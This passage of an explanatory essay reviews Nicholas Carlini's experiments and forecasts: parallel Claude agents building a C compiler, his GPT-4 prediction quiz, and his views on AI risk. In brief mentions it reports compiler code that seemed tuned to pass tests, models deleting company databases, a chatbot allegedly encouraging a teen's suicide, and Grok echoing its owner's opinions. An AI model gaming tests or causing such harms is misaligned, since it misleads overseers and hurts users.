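The mistake in the biography shows a limit of Carlini's advice to judge models by their successes. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works, but a reader can find the error in a biography only by already knowing the facts or looking them up. One mistake isn't enough to estimate how often models get biographies wrong.

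### Sixteen agents and a compiler

By February 2026 Carlini was testing models on a much bigger task, writing a C compiler from scratch. (A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run.) His post *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, on Anthropic's site, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

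Each agent ran in an endless loop, starting a new session whenever it finished a task. It claimed a task by putting a small text file in a shared folder, so that the other agents would pick something else. No agent was in charge. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback, because agents that work without supervision will solve the wrong problem if the tests are wrong.

The arrangement worked well while there were many separate bugs to fix. But when the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler he could trust, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, and recompiling some of those with GCC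 narrowed it down. This let each agent work on different files.

The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled large programs such as the PostgreSQL database, compiled a working version of the game Doom, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. On x86, it had to call GCC for one early stage of starting Linux, because its own code for that stage took up more than 60 kilobytes, over the limit of 32. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Even with every optimization on, the compiler's output was less efficient than GCC's with none. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, and new features kept breaking old ones.

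Chris Lattner, who built the widely used Clang compiler, reviewed the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called the compiler a milestone, though not a revolution. He compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, and saw nothing novel in it. Some design choices looked to him like ways to pass the tests instead of general solutions, and he doubted that the compiler would handle programs outside its test suite well.

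Lattner also qualifies Carlini's description of the project as a "clean-room implementation". The agents had no internet access, but Lattner says that GCC and LLVM, the compiler project that includes Clang, were clearly in the model's training data, and that the model effectively translated large parts of them into Rust. He doesn't object, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang. Still, a C compiler is about as favorable as a large project can be, because it has decades of public examples and excellent tests, so the result is weaker evidence about software that has neither.

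Even so, models have improved enormously since 2024. The quiz took one long conversation, with Carlini directing every step, and a benchmark test in which a model had to use the version-control program git stopped after four commands. The compiler agents wrote 140 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and produce, which is thousands of times as much text as the quiz conversation. They ran about as many sessions in two weeks as Carlini had started conversations in a year. In February 2024 he had found models very bad at writing even an interpreter for a small assembly language he had just invented. Much of the progress was recent. When he gave the compiler task to earlier Claude 4 models, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

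In 2024 Carlini could check each answer as it arrived, but the compiler agents worked without him. He warns that people can easily see tests pass and assume the job is done, when it rarely is. He used to test companies' products for security holes, and he worries that programmers may release software they have never checked themselves.

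## How well do people predict AI progress, and how have his own views held up?

Many people confidently told Carlini what language models could never do, and he suspected that most of them didn't know what current models could already do. In August 2023 he published *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, the web quiz that GPT-4 had largely written for him. Players estimate the probability that GPT-4 will answer each of 28 questions correctly. The first is to name the capital of France, and later ones involve chess, crossword clues, a restaurant bill and a drawing of the US flag. The answers come from the launch version of GPT-4, and Carlini warns players that newer models probably behave very differently.

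### Scoring confidence

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about nine times in ten. The quiz measures this, along with plain knowledge, by the average log loss:

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of questions and pᵢ is the probability the player gave to the actual outcome of question i. If a player gives GPT-4 an 80% chance of success, pᵢ is 0.8 when the model succeeds and 0.2 when it fails. A lower loss is better, and the penalty grows steeply as a player becomes surer of the wrong outcome.

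| Probability given to what happened | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 10% | 2.303 |
| 0.1% | 6.908 |

Suppose a player answers ten questions with 99.9% confidence and gets nine right. The nine correct answers add almost nothing to the player's total loss, but the wrong one adds 6.908, so the average loss is about 0.69. The player would have done about as well by entering 50% every time, which takes no knowledge. If the player had entered 90% every time, matching how often they were right, the average loss would have been 0.33.

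At the end of the quiz, Carlini shows players their own loss on each question beside the average loss of everyone else. Someone who answered 50% every time would have a loss of about 0.69 on each question. In one such table, the others' average was worse than that on 26 of the 28 questions, all except the capital of France and a calculus problem. Over all 28, their average was about 1.40, twice the loss from always answering 50%. The players as a group were therefore overconfident, since well-calibrated players can do worse than 0.69 on a single surprising question but should do at least that well over many questions.

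A few confident misses can dominate an average, so a typical player may have done better than this. If a fifth of the players gave 99.9% to the wrong outcome on a question and the rest were nearly certain of the right one, the average loss would still be about 1.38. The player whose table this was gave near-certain answers to 13 questions and got three of them wrong, and those three misses made up 60% of that player's total loss. Saying 90% on all 13 would have cut the player's average loss from 1.23 to 0.78. A second player, whose results Carlini also put online, leaned the right way on 14 questions, compared with the first player's 15, but never gave the true outcome less than about a 10% chance, and had an average loss of 0.85.

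Players also volunteered, and Carlini chose the questions. He asks visitors to send him more that "reveal surprising capabilities or weaknesses", which suggests he looked for the same thing when choosing his own. Someone with a sound general idea of GPT-4's abilities could do badly on such questions. But a player who noticed after a few questions that the answers were often surprising could have moved their predictions closer to 50%.

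### Ranges that couldn't all be right

The quiz was about a model that already existed, but in November 2024 Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, asked people to predict what would come next. He complained that confident people make claims too vague to refute, such as that AI can never reason, instead of testable ones, such as that no AI system will ever beat a human at Go. His survey has about 30 questions, with answers due in 2027 and 2030. Half ask for the probability of an event, and half ask for a 90% confidence interval, a range that the respondent is 90% sure will contain the answer. He offered to email people every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their predictions.

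In *AI forecasting retrospective: you're (probably) over-confident*, published in early 2025, he pointed out that at most half of the 90% ranges given for a question about competitive programming could be right, even though the answer wasn't yet known. Respondents disagreed so much, and gave such narrow ranges, that no number fell inside more than half of them. If they had judged their own uncertainty well, about nine in ten ranges should have contained the answer.

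This is better evidence of overconfidence than the quiz, since it doesn't depend on how surprising the outcome was. But it describes a group's answers to one question. Some respondents may have given sensible ranges, and someone who was overconfident about programming contests may have been careful on other questions.

Other forecasting exercises had mixed results. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts, whose 90% intervals had missed only once, on the video game Angry Birds, though the article says a second survey spoils this record. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scored predictions of how models would do on a mathematics benchmark and a general knowledge benchmark. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus was well calibrated, while AI experts made similar central guesses but were probably too sure that extreme results wouldn't happen.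 So forecasters aren't always overconfident, and their overconfidence may be worst about extreme results.

### "I was wrong"

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) went back to the talks he had given between about 2018 and 2021 and found that he had been "clearly and obviously wrong" about language models. He had thought of them as toys, perhaps good for translation or for judging whether a review was positive. He kept this view after GPT-2, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which could explain jokes. Around 2021 he was fairly sure that a model trained only to predict the next word couldn't stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

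In the March 2025 essay, Carlini argues for "wide margins of error". He wouldn't be surprised if, within three to five years, language models did most or even all economically useful mental work better than human experts. He also wouldn't be surprised if, in five years, they were cheaper and better but only in ordinary ways. He expects something in between, but thinks it would be a mistake to rule out either extreme.

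The case for rapid growth is that some technologies help to improve themselves. Engineers needed computers to design better computers, and machinists needed fairly precise tools to make more precise ones. Language models may work the same way. To make its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave an earlier model hard problems and trained it to do more of what had led to right answers and less of what had led to wrong ones. Carlini said he would become much more skeptical of this future if, within a year or two, no paper or product showed how to train new models on the outputs of current ones. This test was easy to pass because, by his own account, DeepSeek had already done almost exactly that with R1.

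Carlini's case for a plateau rests on a comparison with the American space program. NASA's share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in seven years and then halved within five more, and after 1972 nobody returned to the Moon for decades. NASA's progress had depended on heavy spending, and it slowed when the spending fell. By his figures, spending on the largest language models had grown about a thousandfold in five years, and OpenAI's expensive new GPT-4.5 seemed only slightly better than GPT-4. If a plateau was coming, he expected more disappointing models like GPT-4.5, little improvement from further training after the main run, and perhaps investors losing patience.

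Because most people he met thought a plateau more likely, he spent much of the essay answering their arguments. Some said a model does a fixed amount of computing for each word, so it can't solve problems that need many steps. Carlini replied that it can write out the steps, as the newer "reasoning" models do. When others made fun of models for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", he repeated his advice to judge models by what they can do. He also offered to write a paper with anyone who could name a set of tasks that people find trivial but no model would solve in the near future. He gave a 70% chance that models would solve the tasks.

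He took more seriously the claim that language models can't produce new knowledge. He said this was perhaps the last barrier he could think of that models might not cross, but that it is hard to define because most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem. He still believed that something fundamental would stop models from improving exponentially, though he had "no earthly idea" what.

### Do wide error bars help anyone?

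Carlini's forecast is very hard to get wrong because it allows for both a transformed world and a modest improvement. It has the same weakness as entering 50% for every question under his own scoring rule. A player who does that avoids a disastrous score but learns nothing and tells others nothing, and a good forecaster should beat the resulting score of 0.69. Carlini gives no probability for either extreme in the essay, so nobody will be able to score his forecast in 2030.

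Some people have done better than that over short periods. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, says that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters he trusts, made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. But in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra wrote that by early March her January forecast for the length of software tasks AI could manage already looked clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. A few months later she thought this prediction had failed too, though on a closer look it was less clear-cut.

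The essay makes more sense as advice to people who are sure of one extreme than as a forecast. Eight months later, in *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) made a recommendation that is more useful to someone who has to make plans, which is to decide in advance what would change your mind. For example, he might support releasing models for anyone to download as long as they can't easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. People can make a commitment like this without predicting when, or whether, models will become that dangerous, but if it happens they have to notice and keep their word even when it is inconvenient.

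### The record to December 2026

AI progress was fastest in programming contests. *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC, the leading contest for university teams, while the best human team solved 11. Forecasts that ruled out a model matching the best human contestants were therefore too low. Carlini had told programmers there was a good chance that models would soon be strictly better than them. The ICPC result only partly supports him, because contest problems are short and precisely stated, unlike much of a programmer's job.

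Carlini underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. When he reviewed the survey answers in early 2025, respondents had guessed that AI would solve no famous conjectures, and he thought they were probably right. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, on November 20, 2026. Dozens of other open problems had been solved in the preceding months. In a single day that October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts full solutions at 63% of these and counts complete, computer-checked proofs for 42%. The 372 included 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as the most important in mathematics.

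The survey defines an AI system as one that works without human input, so a strict reading might disqualify the Riemann proof because of Alpöge's role. Even then, there are so many other solutions that the guess of zero would still look wrong. The results also cross the barrier that Carlini had taken most seriously, because even if every proof combined known ideas, nobody had known before that the theorems were true.

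There was no plateau either. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. So GPT-4.5 was a poor guide to what followed. But Carlini's plateau could begin after another year or two of growth, and his five-year window runs until March 2030. The index also doesn't measure how much useful work models do outside the tests.

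He did best in his own field. In November 2025 he expected that models would "soon" find and exploit unknown software flaws. He cited CyberGym, a benchmark of about a thousand programs with known flaws. The best model found 13% of them when the test came out earlier that year, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 later found 66% with thirty tries at each. He considers repeated tries fair because an attacker can easily tell when an attack has worked. By the following April, Willison was quoting Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, who said that AI-made reports of flaws had suddenly gone from obvious rubbish to real and good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. However, "soon" is vague, and Carlini was studying this ability at Anthropic, so he had better information than most forecasters.

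His two clear mistakes, about language models before 2021 and about conjectures in 2025, were both underestimates. That is a small sample, but it suggests he needed to raise his expectations as well as widen his error bars.

The survey's deadlines haven't arrived, so only questions about events that have already happened can be settled early. The three to five years Carlini gave for models to surpass experts at most mental work end between March 2028 and March 2030. The 70% bet can't be scored without an agreed list of tasks.

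### The risks he worries about

Carlini's uncertainty also affects which risks he thinks researchers should work on. He would tell them to leave the more speculative risks alone if he knew that models would stop improving within a year, and to put those risks first if he knew that models could do anything a person can in two years. Because he doesn't know, he wants people to work on both the immediate and the speculative risks. *Are large language models worth it?*, based on a talk to language model researchers in October 2025, compares the people concerned with each kind of risk to protesters outside a coal power plant. Some are there because of the soot on their houses and others because of the climate, and neither group has reason to oppose the other. He reminds readers that he works for a company that trains these models and would profit from their success.

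Some of the harms he lists had already happened. Programmers had accidentally let models delete company databases, and parents had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself. Criminals had begun using models to search victims' files for blackmail material. Carlini also expects models to automate perhaps 90% of the work in many professions, and companies to respond by firing 90% of the staff.

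Concentration of power is a danger even if the models work exactly as their developers intend. The developer of a language model can control the text that all its users read, whereas the owners of a social network choose which of other people's posts to promote. Carlini's example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. When users asked it about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in 2025, it searched the internet for Musk's opinion and repeated it. The developers said they hadn't intended this and had fixed it. If a more popular chatbot did the same, one person's opinions could reach hundreds of millions of people.

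Carlini exaggerates when he writes that developers can "completely control" what a model writes, since his own research shows that determined users can get past the controls. But most people who ask a chatbot about politics aren't trying to break it, and a developer can influence them by shaping ordinary answers, without controlling every reply. Competition is a better safeguard because people can compare different companies' models, although it protects them less if only a few companies can afford to build the best ones.

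Governments could gain power too. Following one person around a city used to take several people, which limited how many people a state could watch. A language model can read the records of a whole population and write a report on each person. It would make mistakes, but Carlini doubts that an authoritarian state would care.

He is less convinced that AI will kill everyone. He mostly disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and finds the scenario *AI 2027* coherent but quite unlikely. But he objects when people dismiss such arguments as science fiction, because today's models would have sounded like science fiction ten years ago. He now spends about half his time on risks he used to consider science fiction. This work includes studying how well models can automate attacks and how to stop jailbreaks that might help someone make a biological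 weapon.

Carlini says he doesn't know the answer to the question in his title. He works on language models because he thinks they have a very good chance of being extremely valuable. But about 80% of the papers at the conference where he spoke were about making the models better, and he counted at most 20% on anything close to safety. He asked the audience to consider changing what they worked on.
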